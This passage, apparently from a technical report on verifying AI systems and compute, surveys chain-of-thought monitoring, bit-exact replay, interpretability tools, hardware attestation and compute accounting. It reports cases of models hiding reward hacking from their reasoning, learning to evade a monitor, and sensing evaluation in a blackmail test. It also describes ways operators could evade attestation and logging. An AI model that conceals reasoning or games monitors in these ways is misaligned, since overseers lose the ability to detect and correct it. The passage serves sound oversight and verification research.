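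Some of the earlier reassurance may also have come from testing too few models. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its chain of thought, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

Astra's chains of thought are less informative even when nobody asks it to hide anything. The Stack quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model, which describes "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Some chains are empty. This makes a log of the text less useful, even if nothing has been removed from it.

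Developers can cause a model to leave things out of its chain of thought by training on it. Cheng quotes a Google safety report on a small experimental training run that studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The training process had access to the model's written thoughts. Over the run, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent in relative terms, while words about cheating in the chain of thought became 61 per cent less frequent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. An auditor who wants to rely on a chain of thought therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, which the log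 of a single run doesn't show.

Extra training may reverse some of the damage when a model's reasoning has become less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought helps to predict its output. It made all three models tested easier to monitor, although their reasoning had become less informative in different ways and one had learned to evade a monitor. But this method does not reward a model for writing about a computation that has no effect on its output, such as weighing a supplier's name without changing the payment.

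## Would recording every value inside the model be enough?

Recording every value inside the model would show what arithmetic it did in a declared run, but not what the numbers meant or whether the operator ran anything else. If a model takes a supplier's name into account without writing about it, the results of that computation still exist as activations until the chips reuse the memory. An operator could in principle save all the activations, but in practice it doesn't have to, because a verifier with the right information can regenerate them by running the model again.

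### A recipe is much smaller than a recording

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how big a full recording would be. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers, and the basic unit it passes between them is a row of 7,168 numbers for each token. The table estimates the storage needed for a 10,000-token answer, at two bytes per number.

| What the operator saves | Numbers per token in each layer | Size for the whole answer |
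|---|---|---|
| The four rows passed on to the next layer | 28,672 | 35 GB |
| Queries, which the model uses to look up earlier tokens | 65,536 | 80 GB |
| Hidden values in the seven expert networks active for the token | 21,504 | 26 GB |

That comes to about 141 gigabytes, and it still leaves out many intermediate results.

The recipe for regenerating them is tiny. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists what a verifier needs to reproduce a run to the last bit:

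- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the work among chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the chips processed together, at every step

The verifier also needs the prompt and, if the model picks its tokens at random, the random seed and sampling settings. For the 10,000-token answer, the text takes about 40 kilobytes and the batch sizes another 40, so the recipe is more than a million times smaller than the recording. The weights would take about 800 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, but the verifier can use the same copy for every answer. Some servers process new prompts and generate answers in the same step, in which case the recipe also needs the length and status of each request in the batch. This could add a few megabytes.

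Cankaya considers it infeasible to store all activations and suggests that the operator instead save one hash, for example of the last layer's activations at the last token. Nearly everything the model computed for the answer feeds into those activations. If the verifier replays the computation and gets the same hash, they can be confident that the declared computation gives the declared result.

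### Why a second run used to give different numbers

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of additions for each token. A tiny difference can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and from that point the answers from two runs diverge.

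The same prompt can give different results at a busy hour and a quiet one. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab explained that the load on a server changes the batch size, and software divides up sums differently for different batch sizes (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2025). The company argued that the cause is rarely the one commonly given, which was that a chip does many sums in parallel and adds up the partial results in whatever order they finish. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

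Thinking Machines Lab wrote new *kernels* (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model with these kernels gave identical outputs, at an overhead of about 61.5 per cent. SGLang's developers later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent. Cankaya puts the original overhead at only about 20 per cent of throughput.

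DeepSeek wrote its kernels to add numbers in a fixed order during both training and answering. The difficult part was attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones. Software normally splits a long text's attention sums among several processors on the chip when some would otherwise be idle, which changes the order of addition. DeepSeek wrote one kernel that keeps each text on a single processor and another that uses several but adds in the same order as the first. It describes the overhead when generating answers as negligible.

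Xin and colleagues took a different approach with their system, Detent. Many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, but results can still vary when a change in the batch causes a switch from one kernel to another. Detent therefore fixes the few settings that control which kernel is used.

| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* | About 61.5% overhead |
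| The same kernels in SGLang | About 34% overhead |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, as measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token |
| Detent, in the same tests | 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token |
| Recording the batch size, as Cankaya proposes | One whole number per step |

The last option works with ordinary kernels. Cankaya repeated runs with unmodified software and got identical numbers whenever the conditions in the recipe were the same, even on different units of the same chip model. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose kernels did add results in order of arrival. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts how the chips round, so the verifier may not need the same chips. In one test on a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million values in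 an attention block.

A verifier would replay only a sample. Cankaya calculates that replaying 3,200 randomly chosen answers would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported one answer in a thousand. Doing this daily without AI chips might take 30 or more server processors, a modest expense for a regulator.

### Replay still fails on some systems

A program's "deterministic mode" does not yet guarantee deterministic results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define a system as deterministic if the same prompt and random seed, on the same model and set-up, always give bit-identical scores for the next token, regardless of what else the server is doing or how it splits up the prompt. They tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang. Three passed every comparison on a Llama model, but on Gemma 3 4B all four produced mismatches in every type of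 test. When the server split the prompt differently, the scores from vLLM's deterministic mode matched in none of 90 comparisons.

Qin and colleagues then built Vosti, an engine with a machine-checked proof that it is deterministic, under stated assumptions about the kernels and compiler. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it is slower than the standard modes.

*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of looped language models, reports another failure. A rerun on the same machine matched the original at only 30 per cent of positions, and a general setting meant to make results repeatable did not help. The cause was a single attention library, and every position matched once it was switched off.

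Replaying declared answers therefore looks like a nearly solved engineering problem, at least for operators willing to choose their software with replay in mind. A verifier should still test the exact set-up in advance, because an operator could otherwise blame any mismatch on rounding.

### How much of the activations can researchers read?

Suppose the verifier has replayed the invoice agent's run and has every activation. The activations are numbers, with no labels such as "supplier's name". A bound on opaque serial depth limits how many hidden reasoning steps there could have been, but doesn't show what they were about. Finding that out requires an interpretability tool, which translates activations into something a person can understand.

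Researchers often score these tools by the *fraction of variance explained*. The tool describes an activation x in its own terms, and a second step reconstructs the activation from the description. If x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

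*Sparse autoencoders* describe each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then study which texts trigger a pattern to work out what it represents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these tools can score extremely well and still miss a lot. The paper's autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance. But nearly all the variance in that model lies along one direction, which comes from a few enormous values that have little to do with the content of the text. Only about one part in 890 lies elsewhere, and the autoencoder failed to explain 33 per cent of that part. This was only about 0.04 per cent of the total variance, so it barely lowered the overall score. Across the models compared in the paper, the autoencoders left between 12 and 33 per cent of this remaining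 variance unexplained.

The dictionary also depends on chance. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders for GPT-2 from different random starting points, an average of 47 of the 50 most important patterns in one had no match in another. Removing the dominant direction before training eliminated most of this mismatch among the important patterns. Across the whole dictionary, only about half to two-thirds of patterns recurred, so two auditors could search the same activations for different patterns.

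A *natural language autoencoder* produces ordinary English instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The trained autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the layer they read.

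The descriptions reconstruct 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, but that figure doesn't measure how much of a model's thoughts they reveal. The missing variance could be noise, or it could include the one fact the auditor wants. Of the three Claude models tested, Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction score, yet its descriptions were the most informative on four of five tests.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. A supplier's name is a specific detail, so the auditor of the invoice agent would be relying on the less reliable kind of statement.

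The computation required also limits coverage. The tool generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. Reading one layer at every token of a 10,000-token answer would produce about 5 million tokens of description, and reading all 61 layers of a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro would produce about 305 million.

### Can an auditor show that the model did not consider something?

A positive finding can be convincing because the auditor can check it against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

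Some positive findings are harder to confirm. The same tool found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, including in seven sets of tests where the model never wrote that it had this suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the activations might instead have encoded that the prompt looked artificial, and that this encoding would respond to the same experimental changes.

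The reliability of a negative finding depends on the tool's *miss rate*, the share of cases in which the model considered something but the tool failed to show it. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the scenario might be a test. The autoencoder detected this suspicion in fewer transcripts than reading the text did, apparently because it examined only 50 tokens from each long response. But even its descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

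A tool can also miss information because of which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. A tool reading a layer just before the middle of the model picked up references to that scoring system, while tools reading a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

To see how this affects a negative claim, suppose that the supplier's name influenced 300 of 1,000 invoice payments, and that the tool misses 40 per cent of those 300 and falsely flags 5 per cent of the other 700.

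| | Tool reports the name | Tool reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Name influenced the payment | 180 | 120 |
| Name did not influence the payment | 35 | 665 |

When the tool reports the name, it is right in 180 of 215 cases, or 84 per cent. When it reports nothing, the name still mattered in 120 of 785 cases, or 15 per cent. A clean report therefore halves the auditor's original estimate of 30 per cent, which is useful but falls far short of showing that the model did not consider the name. If the tool missed only 5 per cent of the cases where the name mattered, the figure after a clean report would fall to about 2 per cent.

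Reading more tokens doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If ten readings each had an independent 40 per cent chance of missing the name, all ten would miss it in only about one in 10,000 cases. But the readings could all fail for the same reason, such as the tool being unable to put the information into words, or the information being present only in another layer. If that happened in a fifth of cases, the miss rate couldn't fall below 20 per cent, however many tokens the auditor read.

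The auditor also needs to know the miss rate, which researchers can measure only where they already know the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, uses English essays by people with nine different native languages and tests whether the descriptions reveal the writer's native language. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers recovered a secret word from most, but not all, of the models trained to conceal one. Such tests can make the tools look better than they are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that someone who reads only the conversation can solve existing benchmarks, and that the tools often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's.

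Results on planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a tool that answers questions about activations than it did by reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly connected them as cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered.

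The word "consider" is ambiguous here. The supplier's name is printed on the invoice, so the model's activations almost certainly encode it somewhere, but the auditor usually wants to know whether the name affected the payment. An experiment can test that more directly than a description can. Karvonen and colleagues found that the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but made the same mistake in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two misleading parameters. With the replay recipe, an auditor can rerun the invoice agent under other suppliers' names while keeping the model, seed and software fixed, so that only the name changes.

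### Runs that have no recipe

The verifier can replay only runs that the operator declared. An operator could process the same invoice twenty times with different random seeds, log the run with the most innocent-looking chain of thought and delete the others. The replay would match bit for bit, and an experiment on the supplier's name would test only the run the operator kept. A rule that fixes the seed in advance would make this harder, but it wouldn't reveal whether the other runs took place.

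An unlogged training job on the idle cluster has no recipe to replay either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses replay to check captured network traffic later, but such a job can run without producing any network traffic.

Rounding can occasionally reveal extra work within a declared run. Suppose the operator reports a batch of four requests but secretly adds a fifth. With ordinary kernels, the larger batch may change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, in which case a replay with four requests would not match. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on batch size. But in some of Cankaya's tests, going from four requests to five left the numbers unchanged, and the content of the other requests never affected them. Kernels whose rounding doesn't depend on batch size, like DeepSeek's, make replay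 simpler but remove this clue. With either type of kernel, a separate job that ran before or after the batch would not change the rounding.

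## Can trusted hardware record everything that ran?

Trusted hardware could in principle record every job on a cluster, including jobs missing from the operator's log, but hardware that does this is still at the research stage. Every chip would have to run recording software that the operator can't switch off, and the verifier would need reason to believe that the chips contain no way around it. Current chips can only prove to an outsider which software they had loaded at a particular moment.

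### How a chip proves which software it has loaded

The procedure is called *remote attestation*. Nvidia's H100 has a version of it, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes along with other vendors' designs. In outline, it works like this:

1. **The key.** During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip. The key should never leave the chip, and the maker vouches for the matching public key.
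2. **The measured code.** When the chip starts, a feature called *secure boot* checks that the maker has signed the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip also computes a hash of the software it loads. These hashes are its *measurements*.
3. **The signed report.** The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip puts this number and its measurements into a report and signs it with the secret key.
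4. **The verifier's check.** The verifier checks the signature with the public key and the random number against its own, which rules out an old report. It then compares the measurements with the hashes of approved software.

A *trusted execution environment* builds on this. It is a closed-off part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by Aarne (2025), describes how the basic report shows that a device is, for example, a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates, and how the trusted environment adds proof of what code is running inside it.

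The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab want to use these features to document how a developer trained a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that keys in the processors sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check that they match the signatures.

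### What a valid report leaves open

Suppose that each of the thousand chips in the idle cluster produces a valid report at 13:55 and another at 15:05. The reports show that the chips had loaded approved software at both times, but not what happened in between. The operator could have restarted the chips with different software, trained a model, and then restarted them with the approved software. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this limit. A trusted environment makes a record harder to falsify, but a developer can still work outside that environment.

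An approved program can also be general enough to run any code the operator gives it. Its hash is the same whatever code it runs, so the program itself has to record that code.

The verifier therefore needs evidence that the recording software was present the whole time. Baker and colleagues suggest that a firmware update could remove the option, which many chips now offer, to turn secure boot off. The verifier could also demand reports at unpredictable moments and allow very little time to answer. Or the chip could contain a counter that nobody can turn back, which goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. If the operator trained a model on other software from 14:02 to 14:55, the count would be higher at 15:05 than at 13:55. The verifier would know that the chip had run unrecorded for 53 minutes, but not what it had done.

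### A certificate for every workload

Baker and colleagues also describe chips that would sign a certificate for each workload. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or answering requests, and where in memory the model's weights and data will be. Software on the chips checks these claims against the code and data that move through the cluster, then signs the result.

The software has to monitor what happens inside the cluster because checking only inputs and outputs can miss a training run. An operator could disguise a newly trained model as ordinary output, or generate training data within the cluster so that none arrives from outside.

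Signatures don't prevent the operator from withholding a certificate, so the chips also need to keep a count. If a chip's protected counter reads 412 and the operator hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. The counter has to include jobs still in progress, since otherwise the operator could avoid the count by cutting the power just before a job finished. Alternatively, the chips could slow down or stop unless the verifier regularly confirmed that it had received their certificates. The verifier could also compare the certificates with the cluster's total computing capacity.

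The certificates form a complete log only if every processor that can start or carry out work follows the rules, including the ordinary processors that send instructions to the AI chips. Baker and colleagues propose that chips check each other's credentials before working together and list the chips they worked with in each certificate. The system must also cover jobs that have nothing to do with AI, or an operator could hide a training run by labeling it a weather simulation.

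### A second processor beside the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate *guarantee processor* do the recording. It would sit next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure that erases the secret keys if someone tries to open it. In the strongest design, all data and instructions would have to reach the AI chip through an *interlock*, a component that the guarantee processor can read.

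The guarantee processor could then log the work as a *compute graph*, which lists each operation in order, with the data it used and produced. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about ten kernels a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. For the thousand chips, the log would take up 36 gigabytes in an hour. For a million chips, it would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, too much for any one device to store, so the guarantee processors would have to divide up the log and check it together.

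Ten kernels a second looks low. If a 60-layer model writes 20 tokens a second and uses one kernel per layer, a chip that works on every layer runs 1,200 kernels a second. The thousand chips would then produce about 4.3 terabytes of logs an hour, although recording repeated sequences only once could make the logs much smaller.

Three things would have to be true for this log to be complete:

- **There is no other way in.** One cheaper design puts the interlock in the network card, which an operator can replace without redesigning the AI chip. But a job that starts from a drive inside the server might never use the network, so the card would also need to read the AI chip's memory.
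- **The log records operations actually performed.** A short kernel can contain a loop that runs for an hour, so a copy of its code would not show how much work the chip did.
- **The AI chip follows its instructions and does nothing else.** The guarantee processor could recompute a random part of each result. This would catch wrong results, but a chip with a hidden circuit could return the right results and do other work as well.

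A simpler option is to take snapshots of the chip's memory at random times and store their hashes in protected hardware. The operator later has to produce memory contents that match each hash, along with the code and data that explain them. If snapshots came every ten minutes on average, a 53-minute job would have about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping them all. Snapshots are therefore likely to expose long jobs, but they would usually miss a job that lasts a few seconds. Checking the explanations could also take skilled engineers a long time.

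### Who checks the recorder?

The recorder is a chip, or software on one. If its designer or manufacturer adds a hidden circuit that lets some jobs run unrecorded, the log will look complete when it isn't. The claim that a chip contains no hidden circuit is another universal negative. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of such circuits mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing, before the operator or the verifier receives the chip.

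Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. According to Baker and colleagues, the photographs can show that the chip matches a layout, and other tools can show that the layout matches the published circuit design, but somebody still has to check that the design itself has no back door.

The examination also destroys the chip, so the verifier can examine only a sample. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large batch contained a hidden circuit, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at 30,000 dollars, so those 300 chips would cost 9 million dollars.

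In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine how a chip could be attacked between its design and the end of manufacturing, and which defences are available. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommend combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. They also propose that neutral third parties do the checking, since manufacturers are reluctant to reveal how they work. Such inspection can give some confidence in a batch of chips, but it can't prove that a particular chip in the data centre has not been tampered with, because nobody has opened that chip.

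This favours a small, separate recorder. A guarantee processor can be far simpler than an AI chip, and its makers could publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on the answer that at least two give. A hidden circuit in one processor would then achieve little unless two manufacturers had colluded.

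Software raises the same difficulty. The verifier uses hashes computed by earlier firmware to identify the firmware a chip has loaded, but malicious firmware can report a false hash of itself. Inspectors may therefore need to read the first piece of firmware directly from the chip's memory under a microscope.

### Attacks by the owner of the chip

Even if a chip leaves the factory without flaws, the party the verifier distrusts then has possession of it. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted environments and secure boot, sometimes by physical means, such as disturbing a chip's power supply while it checks a signature. Ansari points to a long series of flaws in SGX, Intel's earlier trusted environment. Baker and colleagues note that individuals with small budgets have successfully attacked leading companies' products.

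Vendors can fix some flaws with new firmware, but usually not flaws in the circuits. They generally respond to physical attacks by saying that they don't promise protection against them. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia does not claim that its trusted environment is secure against sophisticated physical tampering. That is reasonable for the products' main use, protecting a cloud customer from other customers and from the provider's software. It is a serious gap when the operator owns the building and wants to hide what it ran.

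An operator that extracted a chip's key could use any other computer to sign reports as if it were that chip. The verifier would receive valid signatures, approved measurements and a count with no gaps, while the real chip trained a model. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of keys, and they recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. This would make it harder to pass off one device as another, but it wouldn't show what the real chip had run.

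Sealed enclosures are the main defence. Four devices on the market have the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody has publicly broken them. But these are small security processors, whereas an enclosure for an AI chip has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne believe that states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures.

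Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Opening and altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state, and if each attempt leaves marks, random inspections will probably find some. This argument works for a large training run, which needs many chips, but not for a back door added at the factory, which would be in every chip from the start.

### Recorders that neither side has to trust

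Other proposals don't need a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own equipment and checks what the other side's equipment does. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system where both sides need to trust only simple analogue components that they can inspect. Its security comes from repeating computations, comparing the results and physically monitoring the site.

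An example is a device that records hashes of the traffic on an optical fibre. The verifier wants to supply the device, because the operator could build one that skips some messages. The operator fears that the verifier's device will leak its secrets. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes a way to satisfy both:

1. A *passive splitter*, a piece of optical equipment with no processor, divides the light in the fibre and sends a copy of the traffic to the verifier's device.
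2. The device computes hashes and sends them to the verifier.
3. A second splitter on that outgoing line gives the operator a copy of every bit the device sends.
4. The operator computes the same hashes on its own machines. If they match, the device has sent the hashes and nothing else.

The verifier can trust the hashes because its own device made them, and the operator can trust the device because the operator sees everything it outputs. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes this as placing the root of trust in physics.

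Either side might choose random numbers to its advantage, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a coin-flip protocol to generate them. In the basic version, each side picks a secret number and hands over a commitment to it. The two sides reveal and combine their numbers only after both commitments are in, so neither can choose its number after seeing the other's.

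Data analysis can follow the same principle. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster for checking the operator's work. The verifier supplies the cluster and runs it inside a room that the operator guards. The verifier knows nobody has altered the computers. The operator blocks radio signals, limits what the cables can carry and makes sure nobody leaves the room with stored data.

This is a good answer to who checks the recorder, and it needs no new AI chips. But it doesn't record what happens inside the chip, and the fibre device would record nothing from a job that stayed within one server. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* therefore aims to limit what hidden jobs can send out. It also doesn't require either side to trust the other's hardware.

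These designs also cover only the data centres the verifier knows about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objected that both sides would at least have to trust a system for tracking chips, because a government could help a company build a secret site. The author agreed that this was very important but left it out of scope, considering it more a political problem than a technical one.

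### What operators and regulators can use now

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-related mechanisms for governing AI, from those that governments or companies could deploy today to those that exist only as ideas. Eight were deployable in at least one form, including export controls, inspections, and records that cloud companies already keep. None of the eight was a chip that logs all its work. The table gives the ratings most relevant to unlogged computation.

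| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Miss computers that the operator owns |
| Software that recognises AI training from usage data | Deployable now with cooperative users | No systematic tests against deliberate evasion |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Not continuous |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term | Weak against states with physical access |
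| Attestation of whole AI workloads | Needs research and development | Flaws in trusted environments, and limited support for large clusters |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Needs research and development | Strong physical security could take years |

The rating for whole workloads may be slightly out of date because it relies partly on an April 2025 statement by Petrie and colleagues that Nvidia's trusted environment didn't yet support jobs on several chips. They expected the next generation to add this.

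The H100 already has on-chip counters for operations, instructions and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers the counters suitable for cooperative companies under domestic regulation but the weakest option against a determined opponent.

Adding a recorder to the AI chip itself would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer starts work until chips without the recorder are no longer useful for the most advanced AI development. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, that point would come between late 2030 and late 2034. Recorders that fit existing chips could arrive sooner, but an attacker could remove them more easily.

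## Can all of the computing capacity be accounted for?

A verifier can't account for every operation on a cluster, but accounting for most of its capacity would limit how much could have run in secret. A chip can do only so much work in an hour. If the known chips spent nearly all their time on declared jobs, any hidden job on them had to fit into the remaining time.

No output can prove that an operator did no more than a certain amount of work. But a verifier who knows the cluster's total capacity can calculate the most hidden work that was possible, without having to find any hidden jobs. If a cluster can do 100 units of work and the verifier has confirmed at least 95, everything else comes to 5 units or less.

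Baker and colleagues call this approach compute accounting. They prefer to count chip use because electricity has many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

### How much could fit in the gap?

The verifier first needs to know how much capacity the declared work used. One way to find out, proposed in the post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, is to rerun declared jobs and record the chip-hours and memory they need. Let v be the share of capacity that verified work used, and let e be the most by which the verifier may have overestimated v. Then

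hidden share ≤ 1 − v + e.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and the verifier checks a period of 30 days. That gives 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million available chip-hours. If the verifier confirms 97 per cent of them, with a possible error of 2 percentage points, up to 5 per cent could be hidden. That is 360,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips running continuously for the 30 days.

If the chips were A100s running at their published peak, the gap would allow about 4 × 10²³ operations. Kimpson and colleagues mention a US executive order that temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 250 times the number the gap would allow, but the same 5 per cent of a million chips would perform that many operations in about two and a half months.

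Small gaps at different sites can also add up. A gap of 500 chips is below the scale that concerns Baker and colleagues, but ten clusters with the same gap could together supply 5,000. They therefore suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each part of the search at half the overall limit.

The gap is an upper limit on hidden work, not an estimate of it. It includes time when chips were broken, restarting or idle, and any job the verifier could not check. If the idle cluster from the earlier example belonged to this operator, the cluster's hour without a logged job would add 1,000 chip-hours to the gap even if nothing ran.

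### What do random checks test?

Rerunning all 7 million chip-hours would take a second cluster of the same size, so the verifier checks a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes how a single check might work. The verifier picks one of the traffic hashes it has received. The operator looks it up and finds, for example, that it covers the answers to two prompts. A separate facility reruns those prompts and rebuilds the 150 network packets that were hashed. If their hash matches the original, the verifier accepts that the cluster did this work.

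Suppose that a share f of the operator's records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. One check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives the verifier a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. If a fraction f of the records is false, the verifier needs about 3/f checks for the same chance, so a false share of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. The number hardly depends on how many records there are, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. The operator must commit to the records before the verifier chooses the sample, or it could correct the ones it knows the verifier will check.

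Sampling chip-hours works better than sampling records for capacity accounting. Suppose one false record out of 1,000 covers a fifth of the cluster's time. A random sample of 300 records would probably miss it, but each randomly chosen chip-hour would have a one in five chance of being covered by it. If 300 randomly chosen chip-hours all pass, the verifier can be fairly confident that false records account for less than 1 per cent of the capacity. That 1 per cent becomes part of the error e.

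Sampling the records cannot find a job that has no record. If the operator submits 1,000 true records and leaves out a training run, the verifier could check all 1,000 and find nothing wrong. The missing run shows up only as unexplained capacity when the verifier adds up the chip-hours.

If the operator tries to close that gap by inventing a job or exaggerating the length of a real one, it submits a false record that sampling can catch, so the two checks work well together.

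*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* argues that after enough successful checks, the verifier can be confident that the cluster had no time or spare resources for hidden work. That conclusion also requires adding up the computation used by the declared jobs and comparing the total with the cluster's capacity. A cluster that spent half the month on declared jobs could pass every check and still have the other half free.

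### Deterring an operator that wants to stay hidden

A 95 per cent chance of detection may be enough if the operator has a lot to lose. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell studied *covert adversaries*, which cheat only if they expect to get away with it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies their idea to governments and AI companies. Cheating doesn't pay if

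p × L > G,

where p is the chance of detection, L is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. If a hidden training run is worth 100 million dollars to the operator and the chance of detection is 95 per cent, a penalty of just over 105 million is enough to deter it. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 500 million.

Cheating repeatedly is riskier than cheating once. An operator that cheats every month, with a 20 per cent chance of detection each month, has a 93 per cent chance of being caught within a year if the monthly chances are independent. But an operator can rehearse its methods in secret on a copy of the verification system and use only those that reliably evade detection.

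Deterrence also weakens if the operator can blame a mismatch on a fault. Suppose the verifier makes 300 checks a day and technical errors spoil one in 10,000. Errors would then cause about 11 mismatches a year, and a guilty operator could claim that the mismatch it caused was another error. *A system overview* therefore recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its usual errors look like, and agreeing on how to investigate mismatches that don't look like those errors.

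The model is of little use for an operator that doesn't mind getting caught. A government that expected a decisive advantage from one secret training run might accept almost any penalty, and the verifier can't reliably estimate G in that case.

### How busy is a busy chip?

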